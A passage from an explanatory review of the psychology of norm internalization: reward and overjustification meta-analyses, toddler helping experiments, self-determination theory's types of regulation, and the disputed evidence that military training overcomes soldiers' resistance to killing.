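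Averaging different kinds of experiments together can hide this effect. Suppose a reviewer combines ten experiments on payment, each with d = −0.40, and ten on praise, each with d = 0.33. The average is about −0.04, so the reviewer could easily report that rewards have no effect, although neither kind of reward had an effect near zero. Adding experiments on boring tasks, where there is little interest to weaken, moves the average further from −0.40. Cameron and Pierce averaged over both kinds of reward and both kinds of task. The 1999 review separated praise from payment and concentrated on interesting tasks.

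How interest is measured matters just as much. In Lehtivuori's analysis, rewards of all kinds together reduced free-choice activity (d = −0.28) but had no convincing overall effect on how interesting people said the task was. People given a prize for good work said they were slightly more interested in the task but spent less time on it when left alone. Whether a reviewer would recommend such prizes therefore depends on whether they trust behaviour or questionnaires more.

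Neither self-reported interest nor the free-choice measure is clearly better. A student may call a puzzle interesting out of politeness. The free-choice measure can also change when his enjoyment hasn't, since he may put the puzzle down when the experimenter leaves because he has been working hard for a prize and wants a rest, or keep at it to prove to himself that he can do it.

In 2001 Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce published another analysis that separated interesting tasks from uninteresting ones. On interesting tasks, they too found that tangible rewards reduced later interest if people knew about them in advance and did not have to perform well to get them. Praise increased interest. When rewards depended on how well people performed, interest rose or stayed the same, as Bardach and Murayama also report. Cameron's group still concluded that rewards are not generally harmful, but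 by this time the two sides agreed about much of the evidence. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about prizes for good performance, and about whether a finding on one common type of reward should be the main conclusion.

Many of the experiments behind these averages were about as small as Deci's. Journals have tended to accept small experiments that found an effect and reject those that did not. Lehtivuori used only published, peer-reviewed articles, so the true effects may well be smaller than those in the table. But selective publication alone is unlikely to have produced the whole pattern, in which payment for doing a task reduces interest, unexpected rewards have no effect and praise increases interest.

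The 1999 review also found that tangible rewards reduced children's interest more than college students', and that praise increased it less. One possible explanation is that praising a child often implies that she should keep going, which she may hear as pressure. Parents and teachers cannot assume that an average based largely on undergraduates applies to a four-year-old.

### Pay at work and rewards as a way in

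Performance pay is one place to look for the effect outside the laboratory. Lehtivuori combined 42 samples of employees and found almost no relation between performance pay and how much people enjoyed their work (r = 0.05, which could be chance). Results varied widely between workplaces. The correlation was slightly negative (r = −0.10) where employees saw the pay more as control than as information. Base salary and positive feedback each had a modest positive correlation with enjoyment (r = 0.19).

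The correlation of 0.05 is evidence against the idea that performance pay generally makes people dislike their jobs. It is compatible with the laboratory results, because experimenters observe what people do with one task after payment has ended, whereas employees in the surveys answered questions about their work as a whole while they were still being paid. Employees who dislike performance pay may also have left for employers who do not use it. But most employers never withdraw pay altogether, so a drop in interest that appears only after payment ends may matter little at work.

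Bardach and Murayama argue that whether a reward helps or harms learning depends on when a person receives it. In their account, a pupil who knows something about the Roman Empire notices what she does not know, becomes curious, and enjoys finding out. The enjoyment is itself a reward, so she goes on. As she learns more, she thinks of more questions, the subject seems more important, and new facts become easier to understand. Each of these gives her another reason to continue, and eventually she needs no encouragement.

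A pupil who knows nothing about Rome never starts this process. A sticker for reading the first chapter might get her far enough to become curious, and she could then start reading to find out more instead of to win stickers. Bardach and Murayama call this change motivation transformation. But giving stickers to a pupil who is already curious may interrupt her. On this view, Lepper's experiment does not conflict with the studies in which rewards increase interest, because the nursery-school children in his experiment already liked drawing.

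This is a sensible way to reconcile the findings, but it is still largely a proposal. Bardach and Murayama reviewed existing work rather than testing the transformation, and they call for more research. The proposal also relies on the activity becoming enjoyable once someone is doing it. That often happens with reading, but a child who starts tidying her room for stickers will not necessarily become more interested in tidying as she does it.

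### Rewards for things nobody enjoys

Many norms involve doing things people do not enjoy, such as waiting in a queue, paying taxes or giving back a toy. Greene and colleagues state that overjustification requires at least some initial interest in the activity, and that the person must clearly see the activity as a means to the reward. A reward for queuing therefore cannot reduce enjoyment in someone who has never enjoyed it. The children in the Iowa studies needed so much prompting to tidy up that a parent who gives a sticker for tidying is probably not making it less enjoyable.

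Cameron's group found in 2001 that rewarding people for uninteresting tasks increased the time they later spent on them without a reward. This may be because people become more skilled at a task and mind it less, or because the task becomes pleasant through its association with the reward, as the early behaviourists would have expected. They may also hope for more rewards. Whichever explanation is right, the finding is a reason not to apply the warnings about rewarding drawing and puzzles to household chores.

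But even this result does not show that rewards help people to internalize norms. The free-choice measure records whether someone does an activity, not whether she thinks she ought to. A boy who keeps tidying because he has got quicker at it has not necessarily accepted that people should clear up after themselves. According to the review *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, virtually all the experiments in the main meta-analyses used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing. They therefore provide little direct evidence on whether rewards help or hinder people in internalizing norms.

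Some norms, however, require conduct that people already have a motive for. A child who sees someone in difficulty may want to help before anyone tells her she should. If a reward can displace that motive, rewarding her for being kind could do harm, so the risk may not be limited to games.

### Paying toddlers to help

Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, tested this in Germany. A woman at a desk dropped something, such as a pen or a ball of paper, and reached for it without success. The toddler could hand it back to her. In one group, the woman held out a toy cube as she reached and gave it to any child who helped, saying "For this, you get a cube." The children had already learned that the cubes made an attractive jingling sound when dropped into a machine. In a second group, she thanked and praised the children who helped,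 and in a third, she took the object without comment.

Only toddlers who had helped five times went on to the second part, which left 12 in each group. The woman now dropped other objects and offered neither cubes nor praise. The researchers had also put a musical toy in the opposite corner, so a child playing with it had to leave it to help.

| Earlier response to helping | Share of later chances on which children helped |
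|---|---|
| No comment | 89% |
| Praise | 81% |
| Cube | 53% |

The cube group differed statistically significantly from each of the others, while the difference between praise and no comment could easily be due to chance. Cubes had not made the children quicker to help in the first part, so they brought no benefit to offset the later drop. Even so, only two of the 36 toddlers stopped helping entirely, and both had received cubes.

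Warneken and Tomasello conclude that toddlers have an intrinsic motivation to help and that the reward weakened it. They use the term to cover more than enjoyment, since the toddlers may have helped because they cared about the woman's problem. The experiment cannot show whether they did or just enjoyed a game of fetching things. It makes the self-perception explanation less convincing, because 20-month-olds are unlikely to reason about why they did something. The researchers suggest that the children may simply have come to treat helping as a way of getting cubes.

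The toddlers may also have been waiting for more cubes. The woman who had handed them out was still sitting at the desk but had stopped offering them. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, found in pilot tests that children who were unsure whether a gift was coming waited. Warneken and Tomasello add that rewards might be useful for children who are shy or not much inclined to help. They could not test this because they had excluded the toddlers who seldom or never helped.

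Ulber and colleagues, at the same institute in Leipzig, studied sharing. In their first experiment, 48 three-year-olds each operated a machine with a puppet controlled by a researcher. The machine delivered three marbles to the child and one to the puppet. The puppet offered some children a small gift in return for a marble, thanked others warmly, and simply accepted the marble from the rest. Later it told the children who had been offered gifts that it would give no more, so they had no reason to wait for one.

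The children who had received gifts now shared fewer marbles than the others. They were also less generous in a new situation, when an adult gave them six stickers and let them decide whether to share. Five of the 16 children who had received gifts kept all the stickers, compared with one of those the puppet had praised and none of the rest. Retaliation against the puppet, which still had a box full of gifts that it refused to hand out, does not explain the difference. In a second experiment with another 48 children, an adult gave the gifts instead, and the children who received them again shared less.

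A replication outside Germany found nothing similar. *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (Zapata Ramírez, 2024), an undergraduate thesis, describes a version of the dropped-object experiment with 51 four-year-olds in Medellín, Colombia, which used toy banknotes as rewards instead of cubes. All 18 children who received banknotes helped at every one of their nine later opportunities. But nearly all the other children did too, so the task was too easy to reveal a moderate effect. The children were also more than twice as old as the German toddlers, and toy money may have meant less to them than a cube that made music.

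An earlier American study suggests that the effect depends on what children are used to at home. In 1989 Richard Fabes and colleagues had primary-school children sort coloured paper to help sick children in hospital. They rewarded some of the sorters, then gave them all a chance to sort more without a reward. Rewards reduced this later helping mainly among children whose mothers approved of using rewards. Perhaps those children had learned to expect rewards for being good. But mothers who favour rewards may differ in other ways too, and dividing the children by their mothers' attitudes left smaller groups to compare.

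## Self-determination theory's degrees of internalization, from 1985

Deci's theory of rewards, cognitive evaluation theory, dealt only with activities that people enjoy, but parents, schools and governments also want people to do many things they don't enjoy. In 1985 Deci and Richard Ryan, his colleague at the University of Rochester, made it one part of a larger self-determination theory that also covers chores and duties. Their account of internalization, organismic integration theory, assumes that people tend to take in the values and rules around them and fit them together, much as children explore without being told to. Adults can help or hinder this tendency, but they don't have to create it. Freud and the behaviourists, by contrast, had described internalization as the result of pressure on a child.

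Deci and Ryan also expected someone who has only partly internalized a norm to behave and feel differently from someone who has fully internalized it.

### Four reasons for telling the truth

Suppose a seventeen-year-old scrapes her mother's car in an empty car park, and admits it when her mother asks about the scratch. *Need Satisfaction and the Self-Regulation of Learning* (Deci, Ryan and Williams, 1996) distinguishes four kinds of extrinsic motivation, any of which could explain her answer.

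Under external regulation, people act to get a reward or avoid a punishment. The girl may think that her mother will find out anyway and won't let her use the car if she lies. She would lie if she were sure of getting away with it.

Under introjected regulation, a person tells the truth because of pressure from her own feelings. She would be ashamed if she lied, or she wants to go on thinking of herself as more honest than her brother. Nobody has to threaten her, but she still feels that she has no choice. Deci and colleagues regard this as partial internalization, because she has taken in the demand without accepting it. Freud's conscience and the behaviourists' conditioned anxiety would both fit this category.

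Under identified regulation, she accepts the value of the norm. She thinks people who live together need to be able to believe one another. But she may not have asked how honesty fits with her other values. She might be truthful at home and lie to a teacher to protect a friend, without noticing the conflict.

Under integrated regulation, a person has worked out how honesty fits with her other values, so it no longer competes with loyalty or kindness. She knows what she would say to a friend who asked her to cover for him, and how to tell someone an unwelcome truth without being cruel. She can therefore tell the truth wholeheartedly.

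Even then, her motivation is extrinsic. She owns up because honesty serves something she cares about, and she may find the conversation unpleasant. Deci and colleagues make the same point about a student who willingly studies biology because she wants to be a vet. In this theory, a person can make a norm entirely their own without ever enjoying following it.

The girl would own up under introjected, identified or integrated regulation, even if she were certain nobody would find out. To tell the three apart, researchers have to ask people about their reasons or look for differences in how they feel.

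### Three needs

According to self-determination theory, how far people internalize a behaviour depends on whether those around them meet three psychological needs. In *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, Deci and Ryan (2000) define needs as conditions necessary for psychological growth, integrity and well-being. People can want something without needing it in this sense. Many want wealth and fame, for example, but they cite research in which those who pursued these goals hardest tended to be worse off psychologically.

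Autonomy is the need to feel that one acts willingly. It differs from independence, since a daughter can willingly take her mother's advice. Competence is the need to feel effective, and relatedness is the need to feel close to other people and cared for by them.

Relatedness gives a child a reason to take up a dull or difficult rule, because the people she is attached to care about it. She also needs competence, because she has to understand the rule and be able to follow it. A four-year-old whose parents tell her always to be honest but never to hurt anyone's feelings will often fail, and may give up. Autonomy is supposed to determine how deeply she takes the rule in. In their study of mask-wearing in Germany, Tögel and Kuhbandner describe the hypothesis that relatedness and competence are enough for introjected regulation, but that identified and integrated regulation also require autonomy.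 A girl with an affectionate mother who never lets her question a rule might therefore grow up ashamed of lying without having decided that lying is wrong.

Parents, teachers and employers provide autonomy support when they consider the other person's point of view, give reasons, offer a choice where there is one and avoid pressuring language. Induction also relies mainly on giving reasons, but in autonomy support the reasons need not concern a victim.

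Autonomy support is compatible with firm rules. In 1984 Richard Koestner and colleagues had six- and seven-year-olds paint pictures, with limits on how messy they could be. The children lost some of their interest in painting when the experimenter said they must keep the paints tidy, but not when the experimenter set the same limits without pressure and acknowledged that slopping paint around can be fun. The study measured the children's enjoyment of painting, but it did not measure whether they came to care about tidiness.

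The early evidence on internalization itself was uneven. In the late 1980s, Wendy Grolnick and Ryan interviewed parents at home and separately asked their children why they did their schoolwork. Children gave more autonomous reasons if their parents offered choices and considered their views, or took more interest in their schoolwork. Teachers also thought the children with autonomy-supportive parents were better adjusted. Deci and colleagues acknowledged in 1996 that they had mostly studied how competence affects intrinsic motivation, rather than internalization.

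### A questionnaire about reasons

*Perceived Locus of Causality and Internalization* (Ryan and Connell, 1989) introduced the standard way to measure the types of regulation. Schoolchildren rated how true various reasons were for doing things such as homework. Avoiding trouble was an external reason, avoiding feeling bad about oneself was introjected, wanting to understand the subject was identified, and finding the work fun was intrinsic. Ryan and Connell left out integrated regulation because they thought few children were mature enough for it, so studies that use this questionnaire with children cannot detect the deepest form of internalization in the theory.

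In four samples, Ryan and Connell found that neighbouring kinds of reason correlated more strongly than distant ones. Children who worked to stay out of trouble often also worked to avoid feeling bad, but were not especially likely to find the work fun. The researchers took this as evidence that the kinds of reason lie in order from controlled to autonomous.

In a second project they asked children why they behaved as they did towards others, for example why they kept promises to friends. This is much closer to a test of norms than asking about homework. Children who gave identified reasons tended to be more empathic and to have better relationships with other people.

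Researchers often combine the scores into a relative autonomy index:

2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external

Suppose three people rate their reasons for telling the truth from 1 (not at all true) to 4 (very true).

| Person | External | Introjected | Identified | Intrinsic | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would be ashamed to lie | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −6 |
| Thinks honesty matters | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
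| Enjoys being blunt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The first person's index is 2 × 1 + 2 − 4 − 2 × 3 = −6. Possible scores run from −9 to 9, so hers is well towards the controlled end, which seems right. But the third person, who enjoys saying blunt things and sees no value in honesty, scores twice as high as the second, who endorses the norm completely. The second person cannot score above 3 without enjoying honesty, because the formula gives enjoyment double weight. Someone who gives all four kinds of reason the highest rating scores 0, and so does someone who gives them all the lowest. The index makes more sense for schoolwork or exercise, which people may enjoy, than for norms.

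Some researchers instead average the external and introjected scores into "controlled" motivation and the rest into "autonomous" motivation. Tögel and Kuhbandner object that this groups people who fear a fine with people who would feel guilty, although only the latter have internalized anything.

The separate scores can reveal differences that behaviour does not. Deci and colleagues report that Ryan and Connell found that children with introjected reasons and children with identified reasons both said they tried hard at school, and their parents considered both groups motivated. But introjected reasons were associated with anxiety and coping badly after failure, while identified reasons were associated with enjoying school and coping well.

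### Watching for dots

Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994) tested the theory experimentally in *Facilitating Internalization*. They needed a task too dull for anyone to do for pleasure, so they had people watch a computer screen for dots of light that appeared at random and press a key each time they saw one.

The experimenters varied three things in how they introduced the task. They gave some people a rationale by telling them the task could teach them something about their own concentration. They acknowledged some people's feelings by saying they understood that it might seem boring. They spoke to some people in terms of choice and told others what they should or must do. Different people received different combinations of the three. Afterwards the experimenters used the free-choice measure to see how long each person kept watching for dots. The participants also rated how much choice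 they had felt, how important the task seemed and how much they had enjoyed it.

All three forms of support led people to spend more time on the task when they were free to stop. No reward was involved, and because the task was boring, enjoyment is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

Among people who had received two or three forms of support, those who carried on longest also reported more choice, importance and enjoyment, but among people who had received one or none, they reported less of all three. Deci and colleagues concluded that support had led people to integrate the reason for doing the task, whereas those who persisted with little or no support had introjected it and were making themselves do something they did not value.

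This is among the better evidence for the theory, because the experimenters assigned support at random and measured what people did. The interpretation in terms of integration and introjection is less secure, because nobody measured guilt or shame. People told they must do the task may have carried on because they thought the experimenter still expected it, which would be plain compliance and would also feel unpleasant. Treating enjoyment as a sign of integration is also odd in a theory that says integrated behaviour need not be enjoyable.

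The experiment also differs from the internalization of norms. There is no shared rule that people should watch for dots, and nobody disapproves of those who stop. The rationale given to participants was that the task would benefit them personally. The researchers looked for internalization minutes after the instructions, so they could not tell whether it lasted even until the next day.

### Affection with conditions

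Deci and colleagues trace introjected regulation partly to parents who make their love depend on how the child performs. The Israeli psychologists Avi Assor and Guy Roth, who have studied this practice, call it conditional regard. It includes both the love withdrawal that Hoffman described in the 1960s and extra warmth when a child does well, which many parents would consider harmless. In the theory, both put a child's needs in conflict, because she must give up some autonomy to keep her parent's affection.

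In a 2004 study, Assor, Roth and Deci asked college students whether their parents' affection had depended on how they behaved in four areas: helping others, controlling their emotions, schoolwork and sport. Students who remembered more conditional affection were more likely to do what the parent had wanted, but felt an inner compulsion to do it. They were pleased only briefly when they succeeded, felt ashamed when they failed, and resented their parents more. The practice therefore seems to produce compliance that lasts beyond childhood, with little sign that the person endorses the behaviour. In a second study, mothers who remembered such treatment from their own parents tended to use it on their daughters, despite having felt its effects.

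In a 2009 study of 169 Israeli ninth-graders, Roth, Assor and three colleagues found that students whose parents withdrew affection after failures were more resentful and less engaged at school. Those whose parents gave extra affection after successes felt compelled to do well and concentrated on grades. Students who said their parents gave reasons and considered their views were more interested in learning. In separate research, Roth found that young adults who remembered conditional affection were more likely to help others in order to feel good about themselves or win approval, while those who remembered autonomy support focused more on the other person's needs.

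This last result matters most here because it concerns kindness rather than grades. But in all of these studies, researchers relied on what children and students said about their parents instead of observing the parents. A student who is angry with her mother may remember her mother's affection as more conditional than it was. In the 2009 study, teachers rated the students' engagement, which rules out the students' mood as an explanation for that part of the results. As with spanking, difficult children may also have provoked some of the treatment they reported.

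### What the large reviews found

Research on the theory has grown quickly, and there is now enough of it for reviews that summarize other reviews. In their introduction to a 2025 special issue of *Motivation and Emotion*, Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan counted 33 new articles that named the theory in 2000, 333 in 2010 and 1,795 in 2020.

In *Student Motivation and Associated Outcomes*, Joshua Howard, Ryan and others combined 344 samples totalling 223,209 students and compared each type of motivation with 26 outcomes.

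| Type of motivation | What went with it among students |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | Success at school and well-being |
| Identified regulation | Persistence above all |
| Introjected regulation | Persistence, but also signs of ill-being |
| External regulation | No link with performance or persistence, lower well-being |

These are correlations, but they fit the theory well. Students who worked only for rewards or to avoid punishment did not persist more than others, and those who worked out of guilt persisted but felt worse. Identified regulation, rather than enjoyment, correlated most strongly with persistence. If the same is true of norms, a parent who wants honesty to last should care more about whether a child sees the point of it than whether she likes it.

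Hagger and McAnally Star (2026), in *Self-Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes*, combined data from 192 studies of employees to test a chain of effects: supportive managers meet employees' needs, which makes the employees' motivation more autonomous, which in turn makes them more engaged, more satisfied and less likely to burn out or leave. The averaged correlations were consistent with each step, but they varied a good deal between studies, and the size of the effects depended on the type of work, the type of employee, and the country's culture and wealth.

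Correlations that fit a causal chain cannot show what causes what. An employee who loves her job may describe an ordinary manager as supportive, and a manager may give more freedom to employees who are already motivated.

Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues (2022), in *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True*, reviewed 60 meta-analyses and concluded that they strongly support the theory's account of types of motivation and of needs, and its usefulness in schools, workplaces, health care and families. Ryan is one of the theory's two founders, and the team did not register its plan in advance. They acknowledge that correlations tend to be too high when researchers measure both things by the same method, such as a questionnaire, and when the questions overlap in content. A pupil who agrees that schoolwork is important to her will probably also agree that she is committed to school, because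 the two statements mean nearly the same thing. Combining hundreds of samples makes an estimate more precise but does not remove an error that most of the samples share.

### Valuing a goal or accepting a norm

Identified regulation includes both working towards a personal goal and following a norm one agrees with. The future vet studies because it will get her the career she wants. The girl who admits to scraping the car does so because she thinks people should tell the truth, even though admitting it leaves her worse off. Self-determination theorists put both in the same category because both people accept the value of what they are doing. But most of the evidence from schools, gyms and clinics concerns personal goals like the vet's. In 2025 Howard and colleagues still listed compliance with the law among the new areas to which researchers were applying the theory.

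The German mask study has the same difficulty, although it concerns a rule that a government imposed on adults. Tögel and Kuhbandner asked the 93 people who said they would still wear a mask in a supermarket why. They measured each type of regulation with two statements. Those who were more afraid of COVID-19 gave more introjected reasons (r = .29), such as feeling uncomfortable without a mask, and more identified reasons (r = .44), such as being convinced that masks protect people. Fear was almost unrelated to integrated reasons (r = .02).

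The researchers suggest that fear helps people internalize a rule up to a point, but does not lead them to fit it to their other values. It is at least as likely that the results reflect what people were thinking about, rather than how deeply they had accepted the rule. The statements about integrated regulation concerned solidarity and social togetherness, whereas one of those about identified regulation concerned protecting oneself and others. People who are afraid of a disease naturally agree that they want protection from it, but have no special reason to feel more solidarity. The study was also exploratory and measured everything at one time, so it cannot show that fear came first.

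Howard and colleagues describe a trial in Korean secondary schools that comes closer to testing a norm. Researchers randomly assigned some teachers to training in autonomy support. In their classes, pupils became more supportive of one another, bullying declined and bystanders more often defended victims. This is useful evidence that a teacher's manner can affect how children treat each other, but it doesn't show whether the pupils had come to think bullying wrong or were just getting on better in a more pleasant class.

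### One line or several

Some psychologists doubt that the types of regulation belong on a single line. In 2014 Emanuela Chemolli and Marylène Gagné analysed questionnaires about work and school with a method that tests whether answers reflect different amounts of one quantity. They concluded that the types differ in kind rather than amount, so adding and subtracting them in an index loses information. One person can also have several kinds of reason at once. The girl with the scratched car may believe in honesty, dread feeling ashamed and worry about losing the car keys.

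Howard, Gagné and Julien Bureau replied in 2017 with a meta-analysis of 486 samples. On average, the types lined up in the predicted order, with neighbouring types more closely related than distant ones. But integrated regulation was hard to tell apart from identified regulation and intrinsic motivation. Since then, some researchers have used statistical models that include both a general tendency towards autonomous motivation and the separate qualities of each type.

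The two findings are compatible, because types can have an order without being amounts of the same thing. Questionnaires apparently cannot identify integrated regulation reliably. For the study of norms, this is probably a more serious problem than the dispute over whether the types form a single continuum, because integrated regulation is the theory's account of what it means for a norm to become fully one's own.

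Deci and Ryan call the three needs necessary, not just helpful. Anja Olafsen and Elise Marescaux tested this by examining whether any employees were doing well without them. According to Howard and colleagues, autonomy seemed necessary for well-being at work, but the results for relatedness were inconsistent. The test is only partial, since some employees may get enough closeness at home.

### Do people move along it?

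The ordered correlations do not show that people move from one type to the next, because they come from comparing different people at one time, whereas internalization is a change within a person. Deci and Ryan allow that people may not pass through every type in turn. In their view, a person who hears a convincing reason may adopt a norm at the identified level straight away, and someone else may stay at introjection for life. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because almost any path is consistent with it.

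Studies that follow people over time are less common, and their results are mixed. In a study published in 2005, Nancy Otis and colleagues followed several hundred Canadian students from eighth to tenth grade. The students' intrinsic and extrinsic motivation both declined, whereas if they had been internalizing the value of schoolwork, identified reasons should have replaced external ones. Schools may become more controlling as children get older, as a defender of the theory could argue, but this explanation needs independent evidence about the schools.

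Geoffrey Williams and Deci had more encouraging results with medical students on a five-month course about interviewing patients. The course taught that doctors should attend to patients' psychological and social circumstances as well as their biology. Students who found the teaching supportive became more autonomous in their reasons for learning, and those who became more autonomous came to endorse the course's values more strongly. The change in values was still there two years later. About five months after the course, the students also interviewed an actor playing a patient. Those with more autonomous reasons and stronger endorsement of the course's values were more patient-centred.

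The study followed the same people over time and included observed behaviour, which answers two common complaints about research on the theory. It also concerned a professional norm that students could follow or ignore in later practice. But the study did not randomly assign students to supportive and unsupportive teachers, so students who already liked the approach may have found the teaching more supportive and taken more from it.

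Wu, Chen and Huang (2025), in *The process and motivations of individual values internalization*, interviewed 20 adults aged 19 to 58 about what mattered most to them and how that had changed. They object that the theory barely describes how people experience the change from one kind of motivation to another. From the interviews they derived four stages, in which people first ignored or resisted a value, then came to understand it, then tried acting on it, and finally made it a stable part of their lives. One woman who had come to value her health said she now rescheduled work to make time for exercise, which she used to cancel for work.

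Interviewees often said they changed because of a major event in their lives or the example of friends, which usefully corrects a literature mostly about parents, teachers and managers. But people tend to remember their lives as more orderly than they were, and the researchers asked only about values that people had ended up holding, so the results leave out values that people tried and dropped. Several of the values, such as health and finding a good job, were again goals that benefit the person rather than norms.

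### Taking in a harmful norm

The process described so far does not require the norm to be a good one. Deci and Ryan think that people have difficulty fully integrating values that frustrate basic needs, their own or other people's. If they are right, there would be some limit on which values people can make their own, but the evidence for it is thin.

Kadhim and Amiot (2022), in *Investigating the impact of eating norms and collective autonomy support*, gave 341 business students in Montreal information suggesting either that most students at their university ate too much junk food or that few did. Some also read understanding or pressuring messages from fellow students that encouraged them to follow the group. When the norm favoured junk food and the messages were understanding, students reported more integrated regulation for unhealthy eating, meaning they saw it more as part of their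 lifestyle and values.

Other results were harder to interpret. The researchers had expected identified regulation and intrinsic motivation to rise too, but in the result they highlight, only integrated regulation did. Students who learned that junk food was normal also reported a greater lack of motivation to eat it, and the pressuring messages made them more inclined to eat tofu tacos. The session lasted less than half an hour, hardly long enough for anyone to fit a new habit to the rest of their values, so the students had probably become more willing to describe junk food as part of who they were. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that choice, reasons and sympathy lead people only towards norms that are good for them.

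## Military training and the ban on killing, disputed since the 1980s

Most recruits have accepted since childhood that killing people is wrong, and the army has to get them to kill anyway. Researchers disagree about what happens to the norm in the process. Most people think killing is permissible in self-defence or in a just war, so a soldier who kills may be acting against a norm he accepts or within an exception he also accepts.

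### Marshall's ratio of fire

S. L. A. Marshall was a journalist who became a US Army historian during the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947) he wrote that, on average, no more than 15% of American infantrymen had fired at the enemy during a battle, and that even in the most aggressive companies only about one in four had. Marshall said he based this on interviews with whole companies soon after they fought. American Heritage (1989) describes how historians came to treat his "ratio of fire" as an established fact.

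Marshall offered several explanations, including fear and a general tendency to leave the work to others, but the best known was moral. In a passage Kilner quotes in *Military Leaders' Obligation to Justify Killing in War to their Soldiers* (2005), Marshall wrote that an American soldier's home, religion and schooling had taught him not to take life. He had absorbed this "practically with his mother's milk", Marshall wrote, and it kept him from firing even though he was hardly aware of it.

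Marshall also reported that men who otherwise held back would fire if an officer was watching or if they were helping to operate a weapon that needed a crew. If he was right, these soldiers had internalized the norm against killing and were merely complying with the order to kill.

He recommended that junior officers give specific orders to fire and that soldiers train on more realistic ranges, where they would learn to shoot at places an enemy might be rather than at a person. The Army adopted both ideas. It also replaced bull's-eye targets with man-shaped silhouettes that pop up and fall over when hit. The reported share of men who fired rose to 55% in the Korean War and 90% in Vietnam.

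### Grossman's theory of conditioning

Dave Grossman, a retired officer who had taught psychology at West Point, built on these figures in *On Killing* (1995). *Trained to Kill*, his 1998 magazine article, gives a short version of the argument. He thinks all healthy people have an inborn resistance to killing their own kind, which he locates in the midbrain. When a soldier is terrified or enraged, the parts of the brain that reason shut down, so he cannot argue himself out of the resistance. But he will still do what he has practised, just as children who have done fire drills file out of a burning school. An army can therefore get him to fire by making firing a reflex.

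The pop-up range trains recruits to shoot by operant conditioning, in which reward makes an action more likely. A silhouette appears for a moment, the recruit shoots, and the target drops at once if he hits it. Enough hits earn him a marksmanship badge, which may bring praise or a three-day pass. He repeats the drill hundreds of times. Shooting at plywood breaks no norm, so he never has to decide on the range whether he is willing to kill someone.

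Grossman also describes desensitization in basic training, where instructors scream at recruits, exhaust them, shave their heads and dress them alike. He believes this breaks down their existing norms and leads them to accept violence as a normal part of life. A harsher method is to associate killing with pleasure. He says that early in the Second World War the Japanese army had young soldiers cheer while others bayoneted Chinese prisoners, then gave the spectators sake and their best meal in months. He adds that modern American training has very few examples of this method because it is so repugnant.

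Orders matter too. Kilner cites a 1973 study in which Vietnam veterans ranked being told to fire as the most important reason they fired, ahead of being fired at. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, about 65% of participants gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to.

In *Military Training and Revisionist Just War Theory's Practicability Problem*, Surber (2023) puts more weight on group loyalty and moral justification. She argues that training teaches soldiers to act as members of a close group rather than as individuals, and to believe that what they do in war is just, whatever their country is fighting for.

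These influences would affect the norm against killing in different ways. A reflex need not change what a soldier believes, and obedience may last only while someone is giving orders. Loyalty to a unit resembles what Kelman called identification, because the soldier may sincerely hold the group's view of killing but only while he belongs to it. A justification he accepts could change the norm itself. Armies use all of these influences together, so researchers could not tell, even from accurate firing rates, how much each contributes.

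The timing is also a problem for Grossman's argument, because on these figures about half the rise came before the training that is supposed to explain it. McKinnie (2016), in *Combat Psychology*, accepts much of the argument but attributes the improvement in Korea to reorganized units and better weapons. The Army had taken only tentative steps towards psychological conditioning by then.

### The missing data

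In 1988 Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's staff college, published an investigation into the source of Marshall's ratio. Marshall had claimed at different times to have interviewed about 400 companies, 603, and more than 500. He also said that he needed two to four days to question a company about one day's fighting. By Spiller's most generous calculation, interviewing 400 companies would have taken him until late 1946, more than a year after the war ended.

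John Westover, the assistant who usually attended the interviews in Europe, could not remember Marshall ever asking who had fired. Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no sign of the calculations he would have needed. Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention".

Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded a rifle company in Europe, found some of the interview notes in a National Guard archive. The soldiers interviewed repeatedly described firing their weapons. He also asked other veterans, from privates to generals, and none recalled a problem with men refusing to shoot.

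Marshall did question troops at length after the fighting on Makin Island in the Pacific in 1943. According to the official account, which two colleagues edited from his manuscript, the troops fired too much. A man who had heard firing but seen no enemy ran along the shore shouting that there were 150 Japanese in the trees. Soldiers fired heavily at the bushes and ignored orders to stop.

Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, interviewed Frank Brennan, who had escorted Marshall to the front in Korea in 1953. Brennan remembered informal conversations of an hour or two with about half a dozen men. Marshall asked what they had seen and done, and took few notes. Firing came up, but he did not ask each man about it. Chambers thinks the famous ratio was probably a guess. Marshall's figure for Korea came from an earlier visit, so Brennan's memories are only indirect evidence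 about it. But McKinnie credits Marshall with the Vietnam figure as well, and if that is right, the whole rise from 15% to 90% depends on Marshall's unreliable methods.

Engen (2011) argues in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* that the ratio would not show a resistance to killing even if it were accurate. Marshall seldom stayed with a company for more than a few days, so he could not know whether the same men held back each time. Soldiers may also hold their fire because they are frightened or exhausted, have nothing to aim at, do not want to provoke an enemy who is leaving them alone, or are following orders. The Canadian Army taught its infantry to wait until their fire would do the most damage, because shooting early wasted ammunition and gave away their position.

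Engen looked for Marshall's non-firers in Canadian records from the same war. Officers who filled in questionnaires about their battle experience complained of too much undisciplined shooting, never of too little. British and Canadian specialists studied how infantry used their weapons in more than 100 rifle companies in north-west Europe, and apparently found no widespread failure to fire. Engen acknowledges that the specialists' silence is not positive evidence, and that some American reports did complain about men who would not shoot. But the specialists would have found it very hard to miss a problem that affected three-quarters of all riflemen.

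### What is left without the figures

Grossman defended Marshall in a 2009 article. According to Engen, he and other defenders argue that many distinguished people believed Marshall and that the critics are attacking an old soldier who cannot answer back. Neither argument provides the missing data.

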